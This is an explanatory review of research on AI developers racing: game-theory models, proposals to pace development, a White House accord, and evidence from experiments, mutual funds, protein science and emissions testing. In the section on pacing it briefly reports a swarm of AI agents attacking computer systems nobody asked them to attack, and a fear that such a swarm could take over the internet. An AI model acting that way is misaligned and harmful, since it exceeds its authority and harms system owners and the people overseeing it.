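Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful because, in their model, a firm that can convincingly promise to be careful leads its competitors to slow down too, and everyone may gain. In Gan's model, how the others respond when one developer slows down slightly depends on the size of the prize relative to the rest of each developer's business. With three developers, the others slow down if the prize is more than three times what each will be worth without it, and speed up if it is less. A smaller prize could therefore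 make one firm's restraint less effective, even though it slows the race overall.

Safety research helps, but developers use part of the extra safety to go faster. If all three raised their safety research from 5 to 25 percent of their computing power, they would also raise their capability research from 50 to 75 percent, taking the extra computing power from customers. The chance of disaster would fall from 75 to 54 percent. With the same amount of safety research and a common rule on speed, it would be 4 percent. For the same reason, Gan doubts that the White House accord, which does not limit speed, would slow the race.

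More productive safety research has a similar effect. If safety research produced knowledge 25 percent faster and developers kept their current pace, the chance of disaster would fall from 75 to 63 percent. But developers would speed up in response, so it would fall only to 66 percent.

Publishing research would remove both forces. If every developer published its discoveries about capabilities immediately, none could get ahead, so speed would no longer help anyone win. Each developer's research would also advance all three developers, so each would take into account the whole hazard from its work. The developers would then choose the same pace as under the common rule.

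Sharing discoveries requires much more openness than developers practise today. A developer that releases a model's weights months after training it still has a head start, and the weights don't reveal all the methods behind the model. Any developer that kept a discovery to itself would regain an advantage, so sharing would have to be enforced. Published discoveries would also reach anyone who wanted them, including foreign competitors. Gan leaves out these competitors, who could easily restart the race.

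### When another rival makes the race safer

Gan's results on the number of developers depend partly on how each new developer affects the danger. The main version assumes that the number of developers doesn't change how dangerous the industry is at a given speed. In another version, each new developer adds a fixed amount of danger. The incentive to race for the prize is strongest there with three developers and weakens with more, so each one may slow down. The total danger still rises in every case Gan calculates, from one developer to five, because more systems could go wrong.

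Polborn, who co-wrote *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, had earlier reached a different conclusion in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025). That paper models competitors who each decide how tightly to restrict a technology. Looser restrictions make it more powerful but also more likely to cause a catastrophe that destroys everyone. The least careful competitor determines the risk for all. If there is no catastrophe, the competitor with the most powerful technology has the best chance of winning a prize.

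The table applies Polborn's formula to a case where each competitor values the prize a tenth as much as avoiding the catastrophe, and the risk rises in proportion to power. A technology that is 10 percent more powerful multiplies its owner's odds against each competitor by 1.3 in the middle column and by 17 in the last column.

| Competitors | Chance of catastrophe when power matters moderately | Chance of catastrophe when power nearly decides the winner |
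|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 6.7% | 41.7% |
| 3 | 6.1% | 39.2% |
| 5 | 4.5% | 32.0% |
| 10 | 2.6% | 21.1% |

Two competitors are far more dangerous than one, but each further competitor reduces the risk. With more competitors, being slightly more reckless is less likely to be enough to win, while a catastrophe is just as bad for whoever causes it. This holds as long as nobody values the prize more than avoiding a catastrophe. It also assumes that the competitors settle on the safest outcome they could sustain. If each expected the others to drop all restrictions, they all would.

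The result depends heavily on the assumption that only the least careful competitor matters. If each competitor's system could instead fail independently, with the probabilities in the middle column, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 13 percent with two competitors and 23 percent with ten. This rough calculation leaves out how independent failures would change the competitors' choices, but it shows that extra competitors are much less reassuring when each could cause its own disaster. AI developers' models probably share some flaws and not others, so the real situation likely falls between these two assumptions.

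The theoretical models give more support for shrinking the prize than for reducing the number of rivals. They differ on whether three competitors are more dangerous than two, but Gan and Polborn both find that the danger grows when the prize is larger or when a small lead has more influence on who wins.

### The case for more competition

Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law programme at the University of Texas, wants many more frontier developers. In *The AI Frontier Must be Fiercely Competitive* (2026), he argues that customers can reward safety only when they can choose between models of similar ability. For example, a company worried about how xAI's Grok behaves can buy ChatGPT instead. Customers also need to know which models are safer. Independent researchers publish studies of how models behave, and a California law, SB 53, requires developers to disclose some safety information.

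Frazier's historical evidence is less convincing. In 1883, a twenty-word telegram cost 25 cents in England, while a ten-word telegram cost 38 cents in the United States, where Western Union dominated. Frazier presents this as a benefit of competition in Europe. But Britain had made its inland telegraphs a government monopoly in 1870, so the comparison is better evidence about private monopolies than about the number of firms. It is also about prices, while the argument about AI is mostly about harm to people who aren't customers.

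Tsoy's finding that competition increases spending on safety also gives limited support to the case for more developers, because the competitors are businesses, such as travel agencies, that all buy from one developer. More agencies can encourage the developer to invest in safety too, since a single improvement benefits them all. But fiercer competition can also lower total spending on safety, because it leaves each agency with less profit to protect.

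Customers' preferences can work against safety when the harm falls on somebody else. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of AI that creates intimate images of people without their consent. The customer wants the image, and the person shown in it is harmed. If one developer refuses, an additional competitor gives the customer another place to try.

Frazier accepts that having many frontier developers may make the worst outcomes more likely, including loss of control and theft of models, but says that concentration guarantees stagnation. The claim about stagnation is too strong, because a few developers have led the AI market for years and their models have improved very quickly. Competition between them may be what drives this improvement, but a market can have that competition with only a few firms.

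The case against having just one developer is stronger. Choi and colleagues point out that if banks, hospitals and government agencies all depend on the same few models, a single flaw could disrupt all of them at once. More suppliers would reduce this danger only if their models had different flaws, and Choi and colleagues think they often don't.

A monopolist may also take too much risk. Suppose a new model has a 25 percent chance of being unsafe. A safe model would earn its developer $10 billion and be worth another $10 billion to customers. An unsafe one would do $100 billion of harm, of which the developer would pay $20 billion. The developer's expected gain from releasing the model is 7.5 − 5 = $2.5 billion, but society's expected loss is 25 − 15 = $10 billion. A monopolist has more time for testing because it has no competitors, but it will use that time only if its own expected losses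 are large enough.

A sole supplier would also be hard to regulate. Frazier notes that governments are reluctant to impose rules that might drive a firm out of a concentrated industry. If every hospital used the same developer's AI, a regulator that suspended it for safety reasons would shut down the hospitals' systems too. In Gan's model, this kind of power isn't a danger, so a sole developer that got through the takeoff period without a disaster would count as a success, even if no government could control it afterwards.

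## Can competing developers slow down without being forced to?

In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause in AI development if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said he would prefer that as well, but that "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement". Fudenberg and Koh quote both men at the start of *Racing to Ruin* and ask why coordination is so hard.

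In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on developers to improve their models more slowly, so that safety work could keep up. He had two reasons. AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors. And in an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He did not want to halt development, but thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. His plan has three steps:

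- Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Anthropic committed to this immediately, whatever its rivals did.
- Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Amodei expects legal obstacles, probably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals, so this step needs government support.
- Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

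Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis all expressed support. In July, 1,386 employees of AI companies had already signed a statement asking the US government to back an international effort to develop the tools for pacing.

Critics questioned the motives for the proposed slowdown or the way it would be carried out. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that the race is dangerous but objects to letting the industry police itself. Karpf also points out that Anthropic was winning when its chief executive proposed slowing down. A slowdown that keeps every firm in its current position suits the leader. Others warned that government intervention could protect established firms from competition. A slowdown could still make AI safer, but these objections give rivals a reason to distrust the proposal.

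By November, Amodei was asking for legislation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, pacing, and speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He still thinks competition can reward safety, because job candidates and customers favour responsible companies and rivals then copy them. But he admits that a company has more of this influence when it leads, and that leading speeds up the whole field.

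### When would a firm stop of its own accord?

In *Racing to Ruin*, two firms advance at the same speed until they decide to stop for good. The hazard is the chance that a month's progress sets off a disaster that ends both firms' profits. It depends only on the more advanced firm, and it disappears once both have stopped.

A firm keeps developing as long as another month's progress would raise its profits by a larger percentage than the hazard, which is the chance of losing all of them. Suppose a firm's future profits are worth $100 billion and a month's progress would raise them by 5 percent. If the hazard is 3 percent, the firm expects to gain about $5 billion and lose about $3 billion, so it continues. If the hazard is 6 percent, the expected loss is larger than the gain, and the firm stops if its rival stops too. If the firm stops but its rival continues, the danger remains and the firm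 also loses customers.

The 5 percent includes business taken from the rival. Suppose 2 points come from serving customers better and 3 from winning customers away from a rival that stands still. When both firms advance together, neither wins customers from the other, so each gains only 2 percent a month. Both would be better off stopping once the hazard reached 2 percent. But each compares stopping with pulling ahead, so competition can keep both advancing until the hazard reaches 5 percent.

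The extra distance can be very dangerous. If the risk of disaster starts at 1 percent a month and doubles every six months, it reaches 2 percent a month after six months, when the cumulative chance of disaster is 8 percent. After 14 months, the risk is 5 percent a month and the cumulative chance is 29 percent.

The firms stop at that point without any agreement if each can immediately see what the other does. Above 5 percent, a firm racing alone would risk its whole business for too small a gain, so it would stop as soon as it saw its rival stop. The rival knows this, so it can safely stop first.

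### What if a firm can't tell whether its rival has stopped?

Suppose the hazard stays at 6 percent, a month's progress raises a firm's own profit by 5 percent and lowers its rival's by 2 percent, and both firms discount future profit at 4 percent a month. That discount rate is very high, so the lengths of time below are only illustrative.

Both firms would much rather that both stop now than that neither ever stops. If both stop now, each keeps its current profit forever, which is worth 1 / 0.04 = 25 months of current profit. If neither ever stops, profits grow by 3 percent a month but face a 6 percent hazard, so they are worth 1 / (0.04 + 0.06 − 0.03) ≈ 14 months of current profit.

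The firm that stops first loses ground until its rival notices and stops too, and the danger continues in the meantime. If the rival takes three months on average to notice, stopping first is worth about 21 months of profit, which is much better than racing. If the rival takes 30 months, stopping first is worth only 12, so a firm that expects its rival to race will race too. Stopping first and racing are equally good when the rival takes 15 months. If the rival takes longer, racing until disaster strikes is a possible equilibrium, though the firms may also manage to stop.

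When detection is faster, rational firms always stop eventually. But each would prefer to stop second, so they may delay. Fudenberg and Koh find that this delay shrinks roughly in proportion as detection time falls.

Distrust does more harm. Suppose each firm thinks there is a one-in-four chance that its rival will never stop. Fudenberg and Koh call such a rival "crazy", though a firm that thought the danger was tiny would behave the same way. The table shows what each choice is worth, in months of current profit. In the first two columns of values, a rational rival stops now, and in the last two, it races until it sees the other firm stop.

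| Average time to notice a stop | Stop now as well | Wait for proof that the rival has stopped | Stop first | Never stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 20.8 | 20.5 | 12.3 | 14.3 |
| 11 months | 20.8 | 21.0 | 13.7 | 14.3 |
| 3 months | 20.8 | 21.8 | 17.5 | 14.3 |

When detection takes 18 months, two rational firms will both stop now if each expects the other to, but they may also end up racing forever. When it takes 11 months, waiting for proof is slightly better than stopping, so the firms won't keep to a plan to stop together. Stopping first is still worse than racing, so both race until there is a disaster. When detection takes three months, stopping first becomes worthwhile, and two rational firms race forever at most 10 percent of the time.

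Better monitoring can therefore make matters worse before it makes them better, and it can also fail completely. In this example, if each firm puts the chance that its rival is rational below 36 percent, both always race, however fast detection is.

### Keeping level with safety research

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, firms can slow down without stopping and speed up again later. Safety, which includes research and institutions, advances at a steady rate. AI models are dangerous only when the most advanced one is ahead of safety, and they stay dangerous during a pause until safety catches up. Fudenberg and Koh use "pacing" to mean that firms advance at the same rate as safety.

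Suppose safety advances at half of full speed, and a month of full-speed progress by both firms raises their profits by 4 percent. Racing then adds 4 percent a month and pacing adds 2 percent. Racing firms accept the hazard of being ahead of safety in return for the extra 2 percent. If that hazard is constant and at least 2 percent a month, both firms do better by pacing.

If the hazard is below 2 percent, pacing can't last, because either firm would gain by breaking away. Above 2 percent, pacing can last, but so can racing, because a firm that slows down alone may lose its lead. Suppose the 4 percent consists of a 10 percent gain from a firm's own progress and a 6 percent loss from its rival's. A leader that slows to half speed gives up half of its own 10 percent gain, or 5 percent a month. If the hazard is above 5 percent, the leader slows down for a while even against a rival that never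 does, because only the leader's model creates danger until the rival catches up. A permanent race is then no longer an equilibrium.

If the hazard is between 2 and 5 percent, the outcome depends on what firms expect of each other. Both can keep pacing if each threatens to race forever once either breaks away. A public promise such as Amodei's might help if rivals believed it and responded. If the hazard were below 2 percent, the promise would achieve little, because rivals would gain by racing whatever Anthropic did.

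Greater danger makes restraint easier in this model, and so does faster safety research. If safety advanced at three-quarters of full speed, the two cutoffs would fall from 2 and 5 percent to 1 and 2.5 percent.

Firms also have to slow down early enough. Suppose the hazard is 3 percent and firms discount future profit at 5 percent a month. Two equally advanced firms will pause to let safety catch up if they are no more than about three months of full-speed progress ahead of it. Closing a gap of that size takes a pause of about six months. If they are further ahead, they keep racing, because a longer pause would sacrifice too much growth and their existing models would stay dangerous throughout.

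### Why hidden models weaken restraint

AI companies often have internal models that are better than the ones they sell. A developer that keeps each new model secret for six months can race for that long before its rival sees any sign of it. If slowing down means working at half speed, the developer gains a three-month lead before the rival can respond.

Fudenberg and Koh calculate how much secrecy is compatible with pacing. The table applies their formula to the same example, again with a discount rate of 5 percent a month.

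| Monthly hazard when models are ahead of safety | What firms may do if all progress is public | Longest secrecy that pacing can survive |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Race | None |
| 2.5% | Race or pace | About 6 months |
| 3% | Race or pace | About 12 months |
| 4% | Race or pace | About 29 months |
| 6% | Pace | Any length |

Secrecy matters most when the danger is just large enough to make pacing worthwhile. Even at 6 percent it does some harm, because any secrecy makes a joint race a possible equilibrium again.

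This is a good argument for Amodei's embedded evaluators, who would see models before release. Fudenberg and Koh suggest METR for this role. But evaluators make restraint easier only if rivals learn what they find. Companies have commercial reasons to keep those findings private, which is why Anthropic redacted METR's report on Anthropic's research. An evaluator could perhaps confirm that a company was keeping to an agreed pace without revealing how its models worked.

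### When is it safer to know less about a rival?

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, information can make a race more dangerous. But the firms in it choose precautions only once, so they can't use what they learn to reward a rival for slowing down, which is one way openness could make a race safer.

The effect of information also depends on the gap it reveals, with a wide gap lowering the risk and a narrow one raising it. In Armstrong and colleagues' formula, a leader for whom beating a safe rival is worth half the value of winning can maintain full safety if it learns that it is 0.5 ahead. If it learns that it is only 0.05 ahead, it cuts its safety level to 10 percent. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager, 2024) examines how, in races between countries, uncertainty about rivals' capabilities affects investment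 in safety.

Frontier developers are close in capability, so detailed news of a rival's progress could make them less careful, while proof that a rival had slowed down could make them more careful. It is hard to give that proof without also revealing progress, because the obvious way to check that a developer has slowed down is to measure how good its newest model is. Publishing these measurements makes most sense when the developer has also committed to a pace that rivals can check them against.

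### What did developers promise at the White House?

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026, just over two weeks after Amodei's first essay. Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia attended the meeting. The companies promised four layers of oversight for frontier models, including internal controls, internal and external audits, and board supervision.

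The accord has no legal force. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (webindia123, 2026) describes it as a moral commitment that leaves room for later legislation, and the White House was considering whether to make the terms binding. The vice president said the administration would rather work with AI companies than regulate them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

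The accord's most important omission is a limit on speed, and Gan doubts that it would slow the race without one. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, external audits could still help indirectly by letting rivals see what a developer is doing, but the firms would first need a limit to keep to. The accord also leaves out Chinese developers, so an American company that slowed down would still have rivals outside the agreement.

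Amodei says the accord recommends steps similar to his embedded evaluators, and Anthropic has begun working with some evaluators. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that OpenAI also wants to pace development. If both companies mean it, two leading developers would be willing to slow down together, a situation closer to the two-firm models than the wider industry is.

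### More rivals, and a danger nobody can measure

Both of Fudenberg and Koh's models have only two firms. The argument that firms eventually stop also works for larger groups if every firm can see all the others, but trust is harder to maintain. If a developer thinks each of its rivals is 90 percent likely to stop when others do, it can be only 66 percent confident that four rivals will all stop.

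The firms in the model also know exactly how large the hazard is, whereas real developers disagree widely about it. Suppose progress raises profits by 5 percent a month, and one developer estimates the hazard at 7 percent a month while the other estimates it at 3 percent. The second will continue whatever the first does. It would look "crazy" to its rival, even though both were following the same rule. Shared evidence about the danger might therefore encourage restraint as much as better monitoring would.

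Greater danger can also have the opposite effect if it persists after firms stop. Fudenberg and Koh consider a technology that stays dangerous once it exists, with no safety research to catch up with it. A firm then compares its gain from progress with

monthly rise in the hazard / (discount rate + current hazard)

Suppose another month's progress would add 0.3 percentage points to the monthly hazard, and the discount rate is 1 percent a month. If the hazard is already 3 percent, a firm needs a gain of 0.3 / (1 + 3) = 7.5 percent to justify continuing, so a firm that would gain 5 percent stops. If the hazard is already 9 percent, the required gain is only 0.3 / (1 + 9) = 3 percent, and the same firm continues because its future is already so doubtful that it has less to lose.

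Firms in both models count only their own lost profits, so the pace that suits them can be far too fast for everyone else. In the pacing example, they race whenever the chance of disaster is below 2 percent a month. Just below that level, the chance of disaster is about 21 percent a year.

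## What do experiments and other industries show?

Researchers can't rerun the AI race with a smaller prize to see whether developers become more careful, so they vary the prize in laboratory contests and study industries that have competed long enough to leave good records. Most of this work tests either whether lopsided rewards make people take more risks or whether people who are behind take more risks than people who are ahead.

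### An AI race with human players

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online, paired them and asked each to run a company in a technological race. In every round, both players choose a safe or an unsafe step at the same time. A safe step moves a company forward by 1, while an unsafe step moves it forward by 1.5 and pays slightly more straight away. The race lasts at least five rounds and then has a 20 percent chance of ending after each one, so it lasts nine rounds on average. The company ahead at the end wins 100 points, worth £2, and if the two tie, they split the points.

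The winner may then suffer a setback that wipes out everything it has earned in the race. The chance of a setback is the share of the winner's steps that were unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60 percent, a winner has a 30 percent chance of a setback if half its steps were unsafe.

The table shows what a player would earn on average, in points, in a nine-round race against a rival that always plays safe.

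| Player's steps | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| One unsafe, eight safe | 109 | 103 | 99 |
| All unsafe | 109 | 49 | 12 |

The rules reward a little corner-cutting in every group, because one unsafe step adds little risk, even in the 90 percent group, and is enough to beat a rival who takes only safe steps.

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. People would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and their general appetite for risk, measured by a choice among gambles, would predict how they played. Neither prediction held. In the main analysis, which covers 338 participants from the second round onwards, people took unsafe steps 55.8 percent of the time in the 60 percent group and 56.4 percent in the 90 percent group. Although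 the two groups played almost alike, a winner who took unsafe steps at the average rate faced about a one-in-three chance of a setback in the 60 percent group and a one-in-two chance in the 90 percent group.

Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10 percent group after seeing how the other two groups played. Its members took unsafe steps 64.0 percent of the time. The difference between groups is no longer statistically significant once the analysis allows for age, sex, nationality and the pairing of players, so lower risk may not explain the higher rate. The groups also played at different times, and South Africans made up 69 percent of the 10 percent group but only 23 percent of the 60 percent group.

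People were more likely to take an unsafe step if their rival had just taken one, a pattern nobody had predicted in advance. In the main analysis, the rival's unsafe step would raise a 50 percent chance of playing unsafe to between 65 and 70 percent. The analysis registered in advance gives a weaker link, from 50 to about 57 percent, which narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. That analysis allows for some pairs being more reckless than others, which would make each player's moves predict the other's even if neither was reacting.

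The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had played safe, those who were further ahead were less likely to play unsafe, but this result is statistically significant in only one of the two full versions of the analysis. Players who had just taken an unsafe step were more likely to take another if they were further ahead, possibly because unsafe steps are faster and so reckless players tend to be ahead.

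The rules also give a trailing player an unusually good reason to gamble. Only winners can suffer a setback, so an unsafe step does no harm to a player who goes on to lose. In reality, a developer in last place could still cause a disaster.

The experiment can't show whether lopsided prizes cause risk-taking, because the prize was 100 points in every group and every player had a rival. It also doesn't show how people treat outsiders, because a setback hurt only the player who took the risk.

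### Language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the same game to seven language models. Over the first five rounds, the share of unsafe steps ranged from 17 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at 33 percent. The share for people was 56 percent. Each model also tended to play much the same way every time, while people used a wide variety of strategies.

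Some of the models responded to the maximum risk far more than people did. Gemini 3 Flash always played unsafe when the maximum was 10 percent, but only 54 percent of the time at 90 percent. Over the same range, Claude Opus 5 went from nearly always playing unsafe to nearly always playing safe.

The wording of the prompt mattered even more. Pham and colleagues told some models how willing their company's executive was to take risks. Changing this description from the most cautious to the most daring raised the share of unsafe steps by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. In the human experiment, a person's measured appetite for risk was almost unrelated to how they played.

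Pham and colleagues also tested whether Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model that is not among the seven, could follow the game. It correctly answered 97 percent of questions about the rules, but only 22 percent of questions about how a move would change the state of the race. A model can therefore make plausible moves without keeping track of who is winning. The frontier models probably do better, but Pham and colleagues did not give them this test.

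GPT-5-nano chose the unsafe option 16 percent of the time in races with three players, 27 percent with four and 22 percent with five. The rate did not rise steadily, and the payoffs changed along with the number of players, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of more rivals. The experiment is more useful to anyone who plans to let AI agents make competitive decisions than to anyone predicting how developers behave, because people still decide how long to test a model.

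### Experiments that change the prize

Andersson, Holm and Wengström (2016), in *Grind or Gamble?*, come much closer to testing whether lopsided rewards make people gamble. They had 237 people in Copenhagen compete in groups of three for 360 Danish crowns (about $61) and varied how the money was split between first, second and third place.

Each player could pay to raise their expected score or to widen the spread of possible scores around it, which made luck matter more. Andersson and colleagues compared the choice to adjusting an old cannon. Moving the cannon forward adds distance to every shot, whereas lengthening the barrel produces more very long and very short shots. Without extra spread, a player could score up to 50 points above or below their expected score. Buying 10 points of spread raised that limit to 60.

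Paying for a wider spread of possible scores is worthwhile if only first place earns a prize, because a terrible score is then no worse than a mediocre one. It is a waste of money if the difference in payoff between second and last place is as large as the difference between first and second.

| Prizes for first, second and third (crowns) | Spread the theory predicts | Average spread chosen | Average effort chosen |
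|---|---|---|---|
| 360, 0, 0 | 10 | 5.5 | 17.5 |
| 210, 120, 30 | 0 | 4.8 | 17.3 |
| 180, 180, 0 | 0 | 3.8 | 17.1 |
| 150, 120, 90 | 0 | 3.9 | 13.8 |

People bought the most spread when the winner took everything, as the theory predicts. The evidence is good because the same people played under all four sets of prizes, and different groups played them in different orders. It is weakest for the comparison with the 210, 120 and 30 split, which doesn't hold in the first contest each group played.

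The effect was small, though. Moving from two equal prizes to a single one widened the spread of possible scores from 53.8 to 55.5 points either side of the expected score, about 3 percent. Under winner-take-all, people bought only about half as much spread as they should have. They also bought some under the other prize splits, where it could only lose them money, but they bought less there as they gained experience.

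The single big prize didn't make people work harder either. They put in about as much effort when first and second place each paid 180 crowns. If AI developers responded in the same way, a market that rewarded the top two equally would produce as much research with slightly less risk-taking. But developers compete for billions, and they don't all start from the same position.

A second experiment supports the main result. *Risk-taking in tournaments* (Schedlinsky, Sommer and Wöhrmann, 2016) found that people took more risk when a smaller proportion of contestants could win. Participants often followed simple rules of thumb instead of working out what their rivals would do, even when these rules led them to take more risk.

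People may gamble in contests even when gambling lowers their chance of winning. In an experiment in *No guts, no glory* (Eriksen and Kvaløy, 2015), 192 Norwegian students could bet up to 100 points on a lottery with an 80 percent chance of losing. Only the student with the most points at the end of the round earned any money. The best strategy was therefore to bet nothing. Against three rivals who all bet, a student who bet nothing would win when all three lost, which happens 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51 percent of the time.

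| Contest | Average bet | Share of bets that were zero | Share of bets that were 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two players | 17.8 | 63% | 6% |
| Four players | 36.7 | 28% | 12% |
| Four players who see the winner's score | 50.5 | 20% | 30% |

Players made larger bets in four-player contests than in two-player ones. But Eriksen and Kvaløy also doubled the prize in the larger contest to keep average earnings the same, so either the extra rivals or the bigger prize could explain the difference.

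The effect of seeing the winner's score is clearer, because nothing else changed. When the last winner had a very high score, the other players bet more in the next round. They saw the gambles that had succeeded but not the many that had failed. AI developers may have a similarly skewed view of their rivals, because a bold training run that fails may never become public.

### Do people gamble when they fall behind?

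When the same luck decides both competitors' gambles, a laggard can't overtake the leader by copying it, but a leader can stay ahead by copying the laggard. Nieken and Sliwka (2010), in *Risk-taking tournaments*, tested a two-person contest in which the link between the players' luck could vary. Most people responded to both this link and the size of the lead, as the theory predicted. Frontier developers use similar methods, so a leader can often protect its position by trying whatever its rival is trying.

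In another Norwegian experiment, Eriksen and Kvaløy (2012, *Myopic risk-taking in tournaments*) put students in groups of three for nine rounds. In each round, a student could bet up to 100 points on a lottery with a one-in-three chance of winning two and a half times the stake. The student with the most points at the end received 600 kroner, and the other two got only a small fee for taking part. Among students who saw everyone's results after each round, those who were behind bet 68 points on average and those in the lead bet 47.

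Other students played the same lottery without a contest and kept what they won. Comparing the groups shows whether winner-take-all pay made people bet more.

| How often students saw results | Average bet when each kept their own winnings | Average bet when the winner took all |
|---|---|---|
| Every round | 49 | 60 |
| Every three rounds | 59 | 55 |

Winner-take-all pay increased betting only when students saw the results every round. When results came less often, competing students bet slightly less than students who weren't competing, though over all nine rounds this difference could be due to chance. The article's published version, Eriksen and Kvaløy (2014), describes only a tendency for people in contests to take more risk when they get results more often. If the pattern is real, the frequent news of rivals' progress that AI developers get from public leaderboards could lead them to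 take more risk.

Evidence from professional sport is mixed. Christos Genakos and Mario Pagliero studied international weightlifting competitions in "Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments" (2012). Lifters must announce the weight they will attempt, so researchers can separate the risk lifters choose from how well they perform. Lifters close behind the leaders took the most risk, while those at the top and those far behind chose safer weights. Lifters near the top were also less likely to succeed than their ability suggested, possibly because of pressure.

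A lifter's rank partly reflects their ability and form, so the study can't fully separate the effect of being in fifth place from the traits that put a lifter there. *Leading effect, risk taking and sabotage in two stage tournaments* examined professional teams in a two-stage contest with an unequal start and found no sign that the trailing team took the extra risks that theory predicts.

If developers are like weightlifters, the most dangerous one may be a close challenger that still hopes to win, since one that is hopelessly behind may have stopped trying. The comparison leaves out the harm that a developer's failure could do to others, because a lifter who attempts too much hurts only their own result.

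### Fund managers in the second half of the year

Mutual funds, which invest money for many small savers, offer evidence with much larger stakes. A fund usually charges a percentage of the money it manages, so it earns more when it attracts more savers. Savers pour money into last year's best funds but are slower to leave poor ones. For example, a fund might gain $500 million of new money if it beats the market by 10 percentage points, but lose only $100 million if it trails by 10 points. A bet with an equal chance of either result would then bring in $200 million on average, even if it doesn't raise the fund's expected return.

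In "Of Tournaments and Temptations" (1996), Keith Brown, W. V. Harlow and Laura Starks compared the monthly returns of 334 American growth funds before and after the middle of each year from 1976 to 1991. Funds that were losing at mid-year increased the volatility of their returns more than funds that were winning, and this difference grew as savers began to follow rankings more closely. The difference was modest, and many losing funds did not follow the pattern.

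The main weakness is that a few monthly returns are a crude measure of risk. Jeffrey Busse repeated the test with daily returns in "Another Look at Mutual Fund Tournaments" (2001), and the effect disappeared. Busse traced the earlier result to a bias in estimates based on monthly data.

Judith Chevalier and Glenn Ellison had better evidence of what managers did. In "Risk Taking by Mutual Funds as a Response to Incentives" (1997), they estimated how savers moved their money in response to funds' performance between 1982 and 1992, and compared each fund's shareholdings in September and December. Funds raised or lowered the risk of their holdings, depending on which would attract more money given their performance so far that year. But the study uses only two snapshots of holdings a year, and Chevalier and Ellison inferred managers' motives from their trades.

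Fear of losing a job can reverse the effect. Alexander Kempf, Stefan Ruenzi and Tanja Thiele found in "Employment Risk, Compensation Incentives, and Managerial Risk Taking" (2009) that managers who were behind at mid-year took more risk than the leaders when their jobs were fairly safe, and less when dismissals were more likely. This may explain some of the disagreement between studies, whose results Eriksen and Kvaløy describe as mixed.

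A developer that is behind might likewise become more cautious if its managers would lose their jobs after a failed gamble, but it might take more risk if they expected to lose their jobs for coming second. The evidence on funds, however, concerns financial risk, most of which falls on savers who chose to invest.

### Scientists who race to publish

Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein studied a race in which speed reduces quality. Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, and most of the credit for a new structure goes to whoever publishes it first. Scientists deposit their structures in the Protein Data Bank, a public database that scores how well each one fits the experimental data. It also records when a team collected its data and submitted the result, which shows how long the work took.

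In "Race to the Bottom", Hill and Stein predict each protein's importance from what scientists knew before anyone had solved its structure. The more promising proteins attracted more competing teams, and those teams finished faster and produced poorer structures. One would want the reverse, because other scientists rely most on the structures of important proteins.

Hill and Stein tested whether important proteins are just harder to study by looking at scientists in large publicly funded projects whose jobs depended less on publishing first. Among these scientists, the link between a protein's promise and a poor structure was much weaker. That makes rivalry a better explanation than difficulty, although these scientists may have differed in other ways.

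"Scooped!", another paper by Hill and Stein, measured the advantage of publishing first. When two teams had been working on the same structure, the second to publish was 18 percent less likely to appear in a leading journal but still received about 45 percent of the pair's citations. So the race was far from winner-take-all. However, the structural biologists Hill and Stein surveyed expected coming second to be considerably worse than it was.

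This is probably the best evidence that racing to be first makes skilled researchers cut corners in their own work, and it shows that the prize need not be enormous. It also supports the idea that contestants respond to how big they think the prize is, and AI developers might likewise be overestimating the value of coming first. The harm was mild, however, because a poor protein structure wastes other scientists' time and a later team can correct it.

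### Garages that pass dirty cars

New York State requires most cars to pass a regular emissions test at a licensed private garage. Drivers want to pass, but the people who breathe the exhaust would prefer strict tests. "Customer-Driven Misconduct" (2013), by Victor Bennett, Lamar Pierce and colleagues, studied 28 million of these tests from more than 11,000 garages.

Garages with more competitors nearby passed considerably more of the cars they tested. They were also more likely to lose a customer whose car they had failed, which gave them a reason to be lenient. The state restricted what garages could charge, so they couldn't easily compete on price. New garages were especially lenient, perhaps because they needed to attract regular customers.

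Bennett and colleagues could not observe cheating directly. They inferred leniency from pass rates after adjusting for differences between cars, so differences they didn't measure could explain some of the gap. Competitors also don't choose their locations at random. Still, the customers' behaviour fits the explanation well.

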